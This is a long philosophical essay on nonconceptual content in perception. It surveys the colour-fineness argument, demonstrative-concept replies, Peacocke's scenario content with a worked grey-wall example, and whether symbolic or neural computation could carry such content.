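# Nonconceptual content in perception and imagination, and whether computation can capture it

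## Content, concepts and computation: the terms of the question

A person with no training in colour can easily see the difference between two very close shades of red when the paint chips are side by side, but she calls both of them "red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003, revised by José Luis Bermúdez and Arnon Cahen in 2024) names the two shades red27 and red29. The viewer has no such names, and no system of shades in which to place them. She sees the colours more specifically than she seems able to think about them.

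Many philosophers conclude that perception has nonconceptual content, meaning that it can represent the world in ways for which the perceiver lacks the concepts. Conceptualists reply that whatever experience presents to a thinking subject already involves concepts the subject has. The dispute goes back to Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It began with perception and has spread to memory, smell, emotion and mental imagery, though Margherita Arcangeli argues that imagination, unlike perception, does depend on concepts. The dispute also bears on computational models of the mind. Computers work on symbols, which look a good deal like concepts because they are discrete and reusable. If we can perceive the world in ways we lack concepts for, perhaps computers cannot fully capture perception. Whether that follows depends on the meanings of "content", "concept" and "compute", and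 philosophers have used at least the first two in several incompatible ways.

### Content and what carries it

The content of a mental state is how the state represents things as being, and it determines when the state is accurate. An experience of a chip as red27 is accurate if the chip is red27. In *The nonconceptual content of experience* (1992), Crane shows how little is required for content in this minimal sense, using an example from Dennis Stampe. A tree with seventy rings is seventy years old, so in a thin sense the rings represent the tree's age. Some philosophers deny that tree rings have content at all, but Crane's point doesn't depend on this because he uses the example only for contrast. Nobody thinks the tree needs the concept of a year, but a person needs that concept to believe that she is seventy.

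Crane generalises the contrast into a definition on which a state has nonconceptual content when a subject can be in it without possessing the concepts that "canonically characterise" its content. The word "canonically" is needed to stop ordinary thoughts from counting as nonconceptual. Suppose that thinking about Vienna just is having a certain brain property, B. Nobody needs the concept of B to think about Vienna, so without some restriction even this thought would be nonconceptual. Adrian Cussins, whose definition Crane adapts, answers that "B" is the wrong description because it does not reveal how the thought presents the world to the thinker. The relevant concepts are those needed to describe how things are from the subject's point of view.

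Content differs from the vehicle that carries it. A sentence, a photograph, or three numbers for the red, green and blue light coming off a paint chip can each record the chip's shade. These vehicles differ in format but can carry much the same content. Vehicles also have properties that their contents lack, as when the word "red" is printed in black ink. In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism* (2011), Toribio discusses the mistake of reading features of a vehicle straight into its content. This mistake is easy to make about the mind because nobody can inspect a thought the way they can inspect a sentence. Toribio also thinks that philosophers have become too quick to accuse one another of it.

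### The conceptual constraint

Someone believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could correctly describe the same state of affairs particle by particle, but that would be a bad report of her belief, because she does not think of her car in that way. Bermúdez and Cahen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call this the conceptual constraint, the principle that a report of what someone believes or means should use only concepts that the person has.

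Two premises support it. The first is that a report of what a person believes, says or perceives must be faithful to how that person apprehends the world. The second is that the person's concepts determine how she apprehends the world. Both premises apply to perception as well as belief, so anyone who accepts both is a conceptualist about perception.

Nonconceptualists keep the demand for faithfulness and give up the premise about concepts. In the case of the chips, a faithful report of the viewer's experience has to mention the exact shade, since that is how the chip looks to her. She has no concept of red27. So the faithful report must use a concept that she lacks. (A conceptualist will say that she does have a concept of the shade, one that she can express by pointing and saying "that shade".)

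Robert Stalnaker drops the requirement that a thinker possess the concepts used to specify a content, for belief as well as perception. He takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, in which the belief is true. Believers need not have heard of possible worlds. This makes all content nonconceptual, but it gives up the demand for faithfulness, at least if faithfulness includes the particular way in which a person thinks of a thing. A well-known problem is that "bachelors are unmarried men" and "unmarried men are unmarried men" are true in exactly the same worlds, so Stalnaker has to count them as having the same content.

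His view is still a useful check on the argument from the chips. The worlds in which a chip is red27 are a small subset of those in which it is some shade of red, so on this description seeing is more specific than thinking but differs from it only in degree. A nonconceptualist who wants a difference in kind must find it elsewhere. Crane thinks that illusions supply one. After someone looks at a waterfall for a long time, a stationary object seems both to move and to stay still, and no possible world matches that experience.

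### Evans and the Generality Constraint

Evans introduced nonconceptual content while explaining how perception enables people to think about particular objects. His favourite example was hearing where a sound comes from. Bermúdez and Macpherson reconstruct his account in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (1998). On their reading, a sound signal acquires spatial content for an animal when it usefully guides the animal's behaviour in space. A rat that swims towards the place where it heard a sound meets this condition without needing a concept of direction.

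Evans thought that a state of this kind becomes a conscious experience only when it feeds a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. He appealed to blindsight, a condition in which patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but, when made to guess, answer questions about that part well above chance. Bermúdez and Macpherson object that the patients' information may fail to reach their reasoning because they do not experience it, so blindsight does not show that information must reach reasoning to be experienced. This objection seems right. Much of the later debate has concerned conscious experience itself.

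Evans's Generality Constraint describes an ability that thinkers have and the swimming rat may lack. Whoever can think that Mary is tall and that John is intelligent can also think that Mary is intelligent and that John is tall. Thinking that Mary is tall uses two abilities, one for thinking of Mary and one for thinking of things as tall, and each can be combined with others. Evans contrasted this with how the brain locates a sound. To describe that process, we must credit the brain with representations of the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but these are used only for that task. Evans remarked that we need not suppose the brain can also represent the speed of light.

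Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts must satisfy this constraint. Toribio contrasts Evans's followers, who hold that nothing that violates it could be a thought, with Jerry Fodor, who took it to be a very probable but contingent fact about minds. Fodor explained it by supposing that we think in a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007), separates two readings that are easily confused. The weak reading is that people who can think some thoughts can also think the recombined ones. The strong reading adds that they can do this because they have separate underlying abilities. A creature could in principle show the same pattern without those abilities, although it would be a mystery why it did. Heck takes the claim that beliefs have conceptual content to require the strong reading, which makes it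 a substantial claim about human psychology that could turn out false.

### How much it takes to have a concept

A concept, on any of these views, is a reusable constituent of thought. What counts as nonconceptual depends largely on how much a person must be able to do to possess a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a spectrum of answers with three marked positions.

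On an undemanding account, having the concept of an F is being able to tell Fs from other things. The viewer tells red27 from red29, so she has both concepts, and the puzzle about the chips disappears. In *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, Eva Schmidt describes her infant daughter crawling to a blue ball and grasping it. By the undemanding standard, the child may well have the concepts blue and ball, and almost any evidence that an animal represents its surroundings is also evidence that it has concepts. Byrne reaches a similar result in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception* (2020). He argues that all perception involves belief and that whoever believes something about X has the concept X, so even lizards and bees perceive with concepts.

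A richer notion requires the thinker to understand the grounds for judging that something is an F. The viewer can see that the chips differ, but it is much less clear whether she has any understanding of what would count for or against a thing's being red27 rather than a closely similar shade. For the infant, this is even less clear.

On the most demanding notion of having a concept, a thinker must be able to justify and defend the judgments that use it. Bermúdez and Macpherson accept something close to this, and conclude that creatures without language have no concepts, because giving reasons is a linguistic activity. Whatever infants and animals represent is then nonconceptual. Both the demand for justification and its link to language can be questioned. A person may judge with good reason without being able to state the reason, and finding a reason for oneself may not require words.

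Two philosophers could therefore agree on every fact about the chips and still disagree about whether the viewer's experience is conceptual, and part of the literature does look like this. The Generality Constraint makes the dispute more concrete, because a psychologist might test whether a representation used for one task is available for others. It also connects most directly with computers, since symbolic programs get much of their power from recombining parts.

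### Different states or different contents

Suppose a colour expert reads a chip's label and believes, without looking at the chip, that it is red27. An untrained viewer looks at the chip and sees it as red27. Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, distinguished two views a nonconceptualist might take of this belief and this experience. On the state view, the two may have the same content, but having the belief requires the concept red27 and having the experience does not. On the content view, they have different kinds of content, because the belief's content is built out of concepts and the experience's content is built in some other way.

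The distinction is awkward for nonconceptualists because, as Alex Byrne, Jeff Speaks and others have pointed out, cases like the chips show at most that the viewer can have the experience without the concept, which is the state view. It also matters for computation, because if only the state view is true, perception adds no new kind of content for a machine to carry. Anything that could carry the content of the expert's belief could also carry the content of the viewer's experience. Perception looks like a special obstacle only on the content view.

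Bermúdez has argued that the state view cannot stand alone, because something must explain why belief requires concepts and perception does not, and the natural explanation is that their contents differ. Pointing to the different roles the two states play in the mind only restates the difference, and pointing to perception's felt quality does not explain why a state without one should require concepts. Toribio argues from the demand for faithfulness that content must reflect how a creature grasps the world, which depends on its abilities, so we cannot properly ascribe conceptual content to a creature that lacks the conceptual abilities.

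*Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism* (de Sá Pereira, 2015) sets out the best-known kind of case behind Toribio's argument. Tybalt believes that Romeo loves Juliet but denies that Montague's son does, not knowing that they are the same man. If the content of his beliefs included only the man himself, Tybalt would be contradicting himself, so the content seems to need to include ways of thinking of the man. Laura Duhau replies for the state view that the difference can lie in the vehicles, since Tybalt has two mental symbols for one person while the content stays the same. De Sá Pereira sides with Toribio about Tybalt, but thinks the state view does better when two people attend to one object from opposite sides, because there we need a content that they share. He concludes that an experience has no single content, only contents that we assign for different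 explanatory purposes.

Schmidt tries to repair the argument by changing its starting point. She notes that having a concept may be only a background condition for being in a state, just as having an address is a condition for opening a German bank account but not part of the nature of the account. She asks instead whether the subject must *exercise* the concept in being in the state. In *Yes, We Can* she describes a woman who reasons from "this cat is orange" and "cats are animals" to "some animals are orange". The concepts the woman exercises and the order in which she combines them determine whether the reasoning justifies its conclusion, so the contents we ascribe to her beliefs must closely match those concepts. If seeing doesn't involve exercising concepts, this reason for ascribing conceptual content doesn't apply to it, and we should ascribe content according to how things look to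 her.

Heck's later paper argues for the content view more directly, from structure. People find their way about with mental maps, and a map of Boston differs from a list of beliefs about Boston even if both include the same spatial facts. No map is the negation of another, no single list of sentences is the right translation of a map, and moving one marker changes its relations to many others at once. Heck concludes that the content of a map is a distribution of things in space, with no sentence-like parts, and suspects that visual experience is similar. This argument treats the format of a state as evidence about its content. Toribio defends the inference on the grounds that if we ascribe contents to explain what people do, then the structure that makes a state behave as it does is relevant to the kind of content it has. This looks like the most promising argument for the content view,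 partly because experiments could undermine it, though Heck admits to knowing little of the experimental literature.

### What it is to compute

A system computes when it turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule whose steps depend only on the form of its states. When someone adds on an abacus, each move depends only on where the beads are, but because the beads stand for numbers, their final position stands for the sum. This definition doesn't require the states to be sentences or to involve concepts.

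Symbolic computation is the special case in which the states are discrete symbols that can combine in different ways, as in classical artificial intelligence. A program might store RED(chip1), RED(chip2) and the fact that the chips are distinct, and derive that at least two things are red. Because the same symbol, RED, occurs in both entries and can attach to any other name in the program's vocabulary, such a system satisfies the Generality Constraint almost by construction.

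A neural network is a computing system of connected units whose states are lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the connection strengths and $b$ is an adjustable constant. The network learns through many small changes to $b$ and the $w$'s. Suppose a camera gives such a network the readings (0.80, 0.12, 0.10) for one chip and (0.78, 0.14, 0.11) for the other. The middle units, none of which has to work like a word, can take slightly different values for the two chips while the last unit outputs "red" for both.

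An ordinary digital computer can run this network by manipulating binary digits. The digits are symbols, but they encode the network's numbers and do not describe the chip in any vocabulary of shades. So a process can be computable, and can run on a machine that handles only discrete symbols, without representing the world in anything like sentences.

Crane similarly argues that the inference to "at least two things are red" shows that the beliefs involved share a constituent, but not what mechanism is at work. A giant look-up table, with the conclusion stored where the premises meet, would give the same answer, and so might a neural network. Martin Davies argues that structured thought does require structured mechanisms, and Heck agrees, at least for a weak version of the language of thought. Much of the disagreement comes from the two readings of the Generality Constraint, since a look-up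 table could match the pattern but would lack the separate abilities that are supposed to explain it. Whoever is right, the argument is about what mechanisms conceptual thought requires, and it gives no reason to think that computation can't capture a state without sentence-like structure.

Whether nonconceptual content defeats computational models of the mind depends on four questions. First, do perception and imagination have nonconceptual content at all, in the content view's sense of "content" and on a notion of concept that requires more than telling things apart? Second, if they do, what format carries it, for example something like a picture, a quantity that varies with what it represents, or a set of bodily skills? Third, can a digital machine carry that format, or only imitate it? Fourth, if a machine did carry it, would it have the content as the viewer does when she looks at the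 chip, or would it only hold numbers that people know how to interpret?

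## The fineness of colour experience and the reply from demonstrative concepts

The example of red27 and red29 descends from Evans's question, in *The Varieties of Reference*, whether we really understand the idea that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. He thought that we have far fewer. Christopher Peacocke made the same point about shape. Someone looking at a mountain range may call one peak rounded and another jagged, but she sees their outlines much more specifically than that. Heck made the point about the many browns of a desk, and added that a longer description would not help, because we lack the concepts for those shades.

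The argument runs as follows:

1. When a person looks at a chip, her experience represents its shade as finely as she can tell shades apart.
2. She can tell apart many more shades than she has concepts for.
3. So her experience represents some shades for which she has no concept.
4. If a state can represent something for which its subject has no concept, the state has nonconceptual content.
5. So her experience has nonconceptual content.

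Most conceptualists deny premise 2, because they think we have many more colour concepts than Evans supposed. A few deny premise 1 and hold that we see colours less finely than we think. Anyone who holds only the state view can also doubt premise 4. Tye separates this debate from the question of how rich experience is, which concerns how much we see at a glance, not how specifically we see each thing.

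### How many colours people can tell apart

There are far too many pairs of colours to show people every one, so researchers estimate the number of distinguishable colours by combining theory with limited measurements of the smallest differences people notice. Their estimates vary a good deal. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, credits Halsey and Chapanis (1951), among others, with an estimate of one million colours under the best conditions, and Chapanis with one of seven million three years later. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives 2,279,381 from work by Pointer and Attridge in 1998, and a more recent entry gives a range of one to two million. These totals cover every colour a surface could theoretically have. When Linhares, Pinto and Nascimento (2008), in *The number of discernible colors in natural scenes*, set out to count the colours in images of fifty real scenes,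 nobody knew how close such scenes come to the theoretical limits.

Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, compares English's eleven basic colour words with an estimated ten million colours and suggests that this gap explains why Evans's question sounds rhetorical. But the comparison counts only single words, which we can combine. Someone who lacks the concept vermilion can still think of a colour as redder than orange and more orange than blood. Mandik thinks such combinations may give us enough concepts without demonstrative ones.

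People can distinguish far fewer colours when they see them one at a time than when they see them side by side. In the usual task, a person sees one sample, then another, and says whether they match. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, reports that in a 1955 study by Hamwi and Landis, most observers could do this reliably for only a few dozen colours, even under ideal conditions. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the side-by-side figure. Much of the dispute is about whether the shortfall lies in memory, concepts or the experience itself.

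### Pointing at a shade

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell replied that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as those we express with colour names. Someone looking at a chip can also think "that shade", using a demonstrative concept. This concept depends on the sample in front of her, so it is exactly as specific as the shade she sees. She needs no name for red27, and she can form another such concept when she turns to another chip. If she judges that the chip is red, she moves from a more specific concept to a less specific one. On this view, the loss of detail between seeing and judging gives us no reason to posit two kinds of content. Bill Brewer developed the same reply in *Perception and Reason* (1999).

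Peacocke objected that "that shade" contains the general concept of a shade, which a person might lack while seeing the colour perfectly well. It's also unclear which concept is supposed to be in the experience, since "that shade", "that red" and "that colour" could all pick out the colour of one chip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, McDowell changed his formula to "coloured thus". This removes the concept of a shade, although "coloured" is still a general term.

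McDowell also accepted that someone who has one of these concepts must be able to recognise the shade after the experience ends, if only for a short time. If she could think "that shade" only while the chip was in front of her, he doubted that she would be using a concept at all.

### Three chips and a short memory

Suppose the viewer has three chips, red27, red28 and red29. When they are side by side, she can tell red27 from red29 but cannot tell red28 from either.

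Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, uses a case like this one against McDowell and Brewer. An examiner puts a chip of red27 on a viewer's left and a chip of red29 on her right, and asks repeatedly whether they are the same shade. She says no every time. The examiner then removes both chips and shows her red27 alone ten times, asking whether it is the chip that was on the left. She says yes five times and no five times. Since she told the chips apart, her experiences of them differed in content. If these contents consist of demonstrative concepts, she had one concept for each shade. But to have a concept of red27 she must be able to recognise the shade a little later, and she can't. So she lacked that concept even while looking at the chip, and the difference between her experiences was not a difference in her concepts.

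Kelly says that this kind of failure is common. For example, someone choosing paint might prefer one of two chips, drop them both and be unable to tell which one she preferred. But his argument requires only that such failures be possible, because McDowell holds that experience *must* be conceptual. Nothing in the nature of seeing seems to guarantee a memory for exact shades. Diana Raffman had argued earlier, from experimental evidence, that our memory for colours is coarser than our ability to discriminate them.

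The objection depends on the recognition condition, and Kelly finds McDowell's reason for it weak. McDowell thinks that a thought must stand at some distance from whatever makes it true, unlike the thought of Wittgenstein's man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head. Kelly points out that the viewer can think, while she looks, that the colour is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a red Burgundy. She can therefore combine her concept with others as Evans's Generality Constraint requires, at least while the chip is there. Kelly accepts the condition for a different reason. If someone saw a triangle and moments later called the same triangle the same shape half the time and a different shape the other half, we would doubt that he ever knew which shape "that shape" was.

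Brewer later revised the condition, and Philippe Chuard, in *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification* (2006), argued that no version of it is necessary. Mandik reports one of Chuard's examples, a woman who has lost all memory of her own life but kept her general knowledge. She can't say whether a triangle is the shape she saw a minute ago, but she can see that it's a triangle, so she has the concept of a triangle. The example shows that we can have some concepts without being able to recognise what we saw before. It shows less about demonstrative concepts, because the woman's general knowledge supports her concept of a triangle and nothing similar supports "that shade".

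A better reply starts from what a person can do with a demonstrative concept while she has it. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, notes that such a person can judge that this garish shade would be terrible in a bedroom, and draw conclusions from that judgment. She can form the concept again whenever she sees the shade, and can even work out that it is the same shade by remembering that it was the first one on the right in the second row of the sample board. This seems enough for a concept, if a short-lived one. But the reply creates a difficulty for McDowell, because he introduced the recognition condition himself to make sure that these capacities were conceptual.

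Mandik shows that the memory data still make trouble for conceptualists who drop the condition. He says that people who conceptualise something they see usually remember it for a few seconds. Nobody confuses a red page with a blue one in the time it takes to turn from one to the other. So if the viewer had conceptualised red27, we would expect her to remember it long enough to compare it with red29. This generalisation about people doesn't depend on a theory of what concepts are. But perhaps it holds for concepts we already have, like red and blue, and not for those we make on the spot. Mandik's own examples, such as the characters of a language one knows, involve concepts we already have.

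The middle chip, red28, causes a problem unrelated to memory. Suppose the viewer points at red27 and thinks "that shade". She can't tell red28 from red27, so the concept seems to apply to red28 as well. By the same reasoning, red29 has the same shade as red28. It follows that red27 and red29 are the same shade, which she can see is false. McDowell avoids the contradiction by limiting each concept to samples that look the same as the original. But then red28 falls under both the concept formed from red27 and the one formed from red29, and the concept formed from red28 covers two chips that look different from each other. The concepts no longer fit the shades exactly. Pelling, in *Conceptualism and The (Supposed) Non-Transitivity of Colour Indiscriminability*, concludes that we can have such concepts only if two chips that each look the same as a third always look the same as each other. Delia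 Graff has argued that they do, though few philosophers agree.

### Whether we see that finely

Kelly assumes that the viewer has two experiences, one of each chip. Mark Okrent suggested to him that she might have only one, an experience of the chips as different. Kelly admits that he isn't sure how to answer this, or how anyone could settle how many experiences a person has.

Papineau gives a reason to take the suggestion seriously. He thinks the visual system sorts each surface into one of a limited number of colours, perhaps a hundred, and separately detects differences between neighbouring surfaces. The viewer sees both chips simply as red, and sees that one is a little yellower than the other. She could then notice a million differences without having about a million colour responses, contrary to the usual assumption that we respond to each chip separately and then notice that the responses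 differ. The viewer's poor performance with one chip at a time may also owe less to memory than people suppose, because there was less detail to remember.

On this account, the three chips no longer pose a paradox. All three look red. The viewer can detect the difference between red27 and red29, but the differences between red28 and its neighbours are too small to detect.

Papineau supports his account with facts about what colour vision is for and how it works. We need only rough colour categories to recognise a ripe cherry, and very fine ones would get in the way because cherries vary. But any difference helps us find the edges of objects. Shadows change the brightness of light but generally not its wavelength, so a small change in wavelength is often a better sign of an edge than a change in brightness. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to contrasts between neighbouring regions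 but carry no information about which colours those regions have. Some patients with damage further along the visual pathway say that everything looks black, white and grey, but easily see the boundary between two surfaces that differ only in wavelength.

If Papineau is right, conceptualists need only about a hundred colour concepts, not a million, plus a few for relations such as "redder than". But his evidence supports a separate difference detector better than it supports the claim that our other colour responses are few. A patient who sees edges without hues shows that a person can have one ability without the other, but this leaves open how finely the rest of us see hues. Papineau allows that the hundred is only illustrative and that painters may have many more. He also accepts, though many people will find it hard to believe, that two neighbouring shades of orange can look exactly like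 another neighbouring pair from a different part of the range, provided that the members of each pair differ in the same direction.

Mandik defends conceptualism in much the same way. A chip might look just light blue when we see it alone and darker than its neighbour when we see them together, as a grey patch can look yellow in different surroundings. He concedes that this first version of his reply runs into trouble with experiments designed so that the chip should look the same in both tasks, and he revises it. Further experiments could clearly help here, unlike with some of the other objections.

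### Seeing before pointing

Heck raised a different objection, which Joseph Levine later developed. If I look at a chip and think "that colour", my seeing the chip seems to explain how I can have the thought. Otherwise I wouldn't know what I was pointing out. But then the experience comes first, so the concept can't give the experience its content.

Brewer replies that the objection is based on the wrong kind of explanation. On his view, seeing the chip's colour just *is* having a state whose content includes the concept "that shade", so the concept doesn't cause the experience and doesn't have to come before it.

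This is coherent, but it doesn't explain how the demonstrative gets its reference. An ordinary demonstrative like "that dog" usually refers to a particular dog because the speaker sees it and attends to it. Brewer can't say the same about shades, because seeing the shade is what he wants the concept to account for. *Attention and demonstratives* draws on Zenon Pylyshyn's proposal that early vision picks out and tracks objects without using concepts. If so, demonstrative thought may rest on something nonconceptual. But Pylyshyn's mechanism is unconscious and tracks objects, not shades, so a conceptualist could accept it and still deny that any *experience* comes before the concept.

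Heck also asked about someone who hallucinates a colour that doesn't occur in nature and that she has never seen. There is no sample to fix what "that shade" means, so she seems to have the experience without the concept. Bengson, Grube and Korman (2011), in *A New Framework for Conceptualism*, reply by distinguishing a person's sensory awareness of a colour from her experience representing something as having that colour. On their view, she can be aware of a colour even if nothing around her has it, and this awareness is enough for a demonstrative concept.

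The answer also helps with the priority objection, because it puts sensory awareness before the concept. But nonconceptualists may think it concedes their point. They wanted a way for the shade to be present to the viewer without her having a concept of it, and sensory awareness provides one. The remaining dispute is whether this awareness has content, that is, whether it can be accurate or inaccurate in its own right. If it only acquaints her with a colour, without representing where or whether the colour occurs, it can't be inaccurate, and conceptualism about content survives.

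### The same wall in sun and shade

The fourth objection, also Kelly's, concerns lighting. Part of a white wall is in sunlight and part is in shadow. We see that the wall is the same colour all over, but the two parts look different. "That colour" refers to the wall's colour whichever part we point at, so it leaves out the difference. Peacocke, although himself a nonconceptualist, thought this argument fails. The viewer can also have concepts of the lighting, so a conceptualist can say that the viewer sees one colour, brightly lit here and dimly lit there.

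Peacocke's reply works for a sharp contrast between sun and shadow. It works less well for a wall on which the light fades gradually, because we can see much finer differences in illumination than we can describe. The conceptualist would have to add another demonstrative, "lit thus", which would raise the same questions about memory and priority as "coloured thus".

Alternatively, the concept might refer to the colour as it looks from here and now. Kelly thinks that McDowell and Brewer need this. He imagines a fog slowly clearing around a chip, so that the chip's colour stays the same while the way it looks changes. A concept of the chip's colour alone could not capture those changes. But Mandik notes that a concept of the colour as it looks makes the priority objection harder to answer, because we have explained the concept by appeal to how things look, which is what the concept was supposed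 to explain. So a conceptualist who answers Kelly in this way is more vulnerable to Heck and Levine.

Settegast thinks all these objections mistake the sensory character of an experience for its content. Borrowing an old distinction between form and matter, Settegast takes the content to be a conceptual pattern, such as *magpie* or *this blue*, and the sensory character to be the form in which that pattern comes to us. One pattern can appear in many sensory forms. We go on seeing a magpie as it hops about and its colours shift. Similarly, a single blue can look different on a woollen carpet and on a steel ball, and a white wall can look uneven without our seeing it as having several colours. On this view the sensory side of experience is finer than our concepts, as Evans thought, but this doesn't matter because the extra detail isn't content. We can form a new concept such as "this blue"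 when we have a use for the detail.

This also gives Settegast an answer to the question of whether an experience contains "that shade" or "that red". Two people with different concepts may have experiences that are alike in sensory character but differ in content, as one person's experiences do when they see the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit.

I doubt that the detail can be kept out of the content so easily.

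A nonconceptualist might reasonably answer this way. Suppose a slight tint in the lighting makes the red27 chip look exactly like red29. The viewer seems to be seeing its colour slightly wrongly, but if her experience's only content is that the chip is red, the experience is accurate. Settegast accepts that a sensory difference need not make a difference to truth, and would say the viewer makes no mistake until she singles out the shade. This reply protects conceptualism, but it means that an experience can't misrepresent a shade the viewer has not distinguished from its neighbours.

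### What the argument can establish

Even if all the replies fail and the viewer sees red27 without having any concept of it, premise 4 still needs a defence. The argument from fineness concerns only which concepts she possesses, so on its own it supports only the state view. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Thomas Crowther calls this view possessional nonconceptualism, in contrast to compositional nonconceptualism, on which the content itself is not composed of concepts.

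To reach the content view, nonconceptualists need a further argument, such as Bermúdez's or Toribio's that the state view is untenable without the content view. Either would justify the step, but neither depends on how many shades of red there are.

Conceptualists can't conclude much from winning the argument either. Suppose everyone could form a demonstrative concept for every shade she saw, and remembered colours perfectly. Nobody would then see a shade she couldn't think about, but it wouldn't follow that she needed the concept to see the shade. Perhaps she sees the colour first and can always go on to form a concept of it. Annalisa Coliva and Bermúdez have both made this point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Conceptualism says that she could not have the experience without the concept. Demonstrative concepts remove one objection to this claim, but conceptualists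 still need an argument for it. McDowell supports it with his view that experience can justify beliefs only if it is conceptual.

### The waterfall and the first concepts

In 1988 Crane argued for nonconceptual content from the waterfall illusion, not from the fineness of experience. When a rock beside the falling water seems to a person both to drift and to stay still, he claimed, her experience represents it as both moving and not moving. Nobody could rationally believe that the rock is both. If conceptual contents have to be consistent, as he assumed, the content of the experience is not conceptual.

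D. H. Mellor replied that the person has two conflicting experiences, not a single contradictory one. People often have conflicting beliefs, and no one infers from this that beliefs are nonconceptual. It is as hard to decide whether she has one experience or two as it was in the case of Kelly's viewer with her two chips. York Gunther, in *Content, illusion, partition* (2001), adds that a state with nonconceptual content must represent some feature of the world to its subject. We can have an itch without the concept of an itch, but that alone doesn't give the itch nonconceptual content. The illusion therefore helps Crane only if the drifting is part of how the rock looks, and not a strange sensation that comes with looking at it.

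The assumption about consistency is also questionable. "The rock is moving and not moving" contains only ordinary concepts, and we understand it well enough to know that it can't be true. So a conceptual content can be contradictory, even if we can't rationally believe it. The illusion may show only that we can see things we couldn't believe. That would be a difference between the attitudes of seeing and believing, and would leave open whether they have the same kind of content.

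The argument from learning starts from the idea that people seem to learn what red is by seeing red things. They could not learn it this way if they needed the concept red before they could see anything as red. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that, unless perception has nonconceptual content from which we can learn, we must suppose that our basic observational concepts are innate. She thinks this is too much to accept.

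Not every concept raises the problem. Crane describes a child and a scientist looking at a cathode ray tube, which only the scientist can recognise as one. The child might see it as grey, shiny and tubular, and use those concepts to help her learn the new one. The problem begins with concepts like grey, which she can't build from simpler ones, or at least can't keep doing so indefinitely.

A conceptualist can answer that the child gets her first concepts and her first experiences of this kind together. Settegast says something similar about demonstratives. When someone first picks out *this* blue from the other blues, she changes what she sees by forming the concept, rather than extracting the concept from an experience that already had it as content. This plausibly explains how a person who already sees things as blue comes to see finer distinctions among blues. It explains much less about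 how she came to see anything as blue, since she then had no broader colour concept to divide. The conceptualist could say that she acquired a group of colour concepts at once, perhaps in learning to talk. But then we have to ask what her colour experience was like before that, and whether it represented anything.

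## Peacocke's account of perceptual content

If a child's colour experience represents something before she has any colour concepts, we should be able to say what it represents without crediting her with those concepts. Christopher Peacocke worked out the most detailed way of doing this in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). On his account, an experience represents the space around the perceiver as filled in a certain way, and is accurate if the space is filled that way. In *Scenarios, Concepts and Perception* (1992) he takes the most basic content of an experience to be a type of arrangement, which covers every way of filling the space that would make the experience accurate. He calls this scenario content, and thinks it is basic because all the other kinds of content that experiences have depend on it.

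### Filling the space around a body

Peacocke specifies directions and distances relative to the perceiver's body. For human vision, the origin might be the centre of the chest, with axes running from back to front, left to right and down to up. The orientation of the body matters as well as that of the eyes. Someone who looks straight ahead at Buckingham Palace sees it as in front of her. If she turns her body to the right but keeps her face towards the palace, her view may be exactly the same, but the palace now looks off to one side.

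Next, take every direction $d$ and distance $r$ from the origin, as finely as the perceiver can tell them apart. For each such point we say whether there is a surface there and, if so, what it is like. (Peacocke also includes whether the surface is solid, which I leave out of the formula.) A filling $s$ is a complete set of answers:

$$s(d,r) = \text{empty} \quad \text{or} \quad s(d,r) = (\text{orientation, hue, saturation, brightness})$$

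Let $F$ be the set of all possible fillings. The scenario content of an experience $e$ is the set of fillings that fit how things look in $e$:

$$S_e = \{\, s \in F : s \text{ fits how things look in } e \,\}$$

To find out whether the experience is accurate, we lay the origin and axes on the perceiver's actual body, at the time and place of the experience, and see how the space around her is really filled. Call that filling $s^*$. Then

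$$e \text{ is accurate if and only if } s^* \in S_e$$

We need the last step because one scenario can fit many places. Two people in different rooms might have experiences with the same scenario, but only one of the experiences might be accurate. The scenario is true or false only when we attach it to a particular body at a particular time. Peacocke calls the result a positioned scenario.

The definition assumes that things look some way to the perceiver, and does not explain why her experience has the scenario it has. A camera with a depth sensor also produces a list of directions, distances and colours, which picks out a set of fillings just as well, but this does not settle whether anything looks any way to the camera.

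### A grey wall two metres away

Suppose a viewer stands facing a flat grey wall that looks two metres away. She can judge its distance to within ten centimetres, and the wall fills her view up to 30° from straight ahead in every direction. Since the wall is flat, its edges are further from her than its centre. At an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, a wall two metres away is $2/\cos\theta$ metres from her, which at 30° comes to about 2.31 metres. Her experience therefore allows a surface at any distance $r$ for which

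$$\frac{1.9}{\cos\theta} \le r \le \frac{2.1}{\cos\theta}$$

Suppose also that the wall looks to her as if it faces her squarely, give or take 5°, with a saturation of at most 0.05 and a brightness between 0.45 and 0.55, on scales from 0 to 1. We can leave hue open, because it hardly matters at such low saturation. The scenario is then the set of all fillings in which, in each direction in front of her, the space is empty up to a surface within these limits.

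If the wall is 1.96 metres away, square to her, with saturation 0.01 and brightness 0.52, it is in the set and her experience is accurate. If it is 2.3 metres away and otherwise the same, it isn't in the set, and her experience is inaccurate because the wall looks nearer than it is. A sheet of painted plywood 1.96 metres away with a stack of chairs behind it is also in the set, because the scenario doesn't specify what lies behind the surface or whether the surface belongs to a wall.

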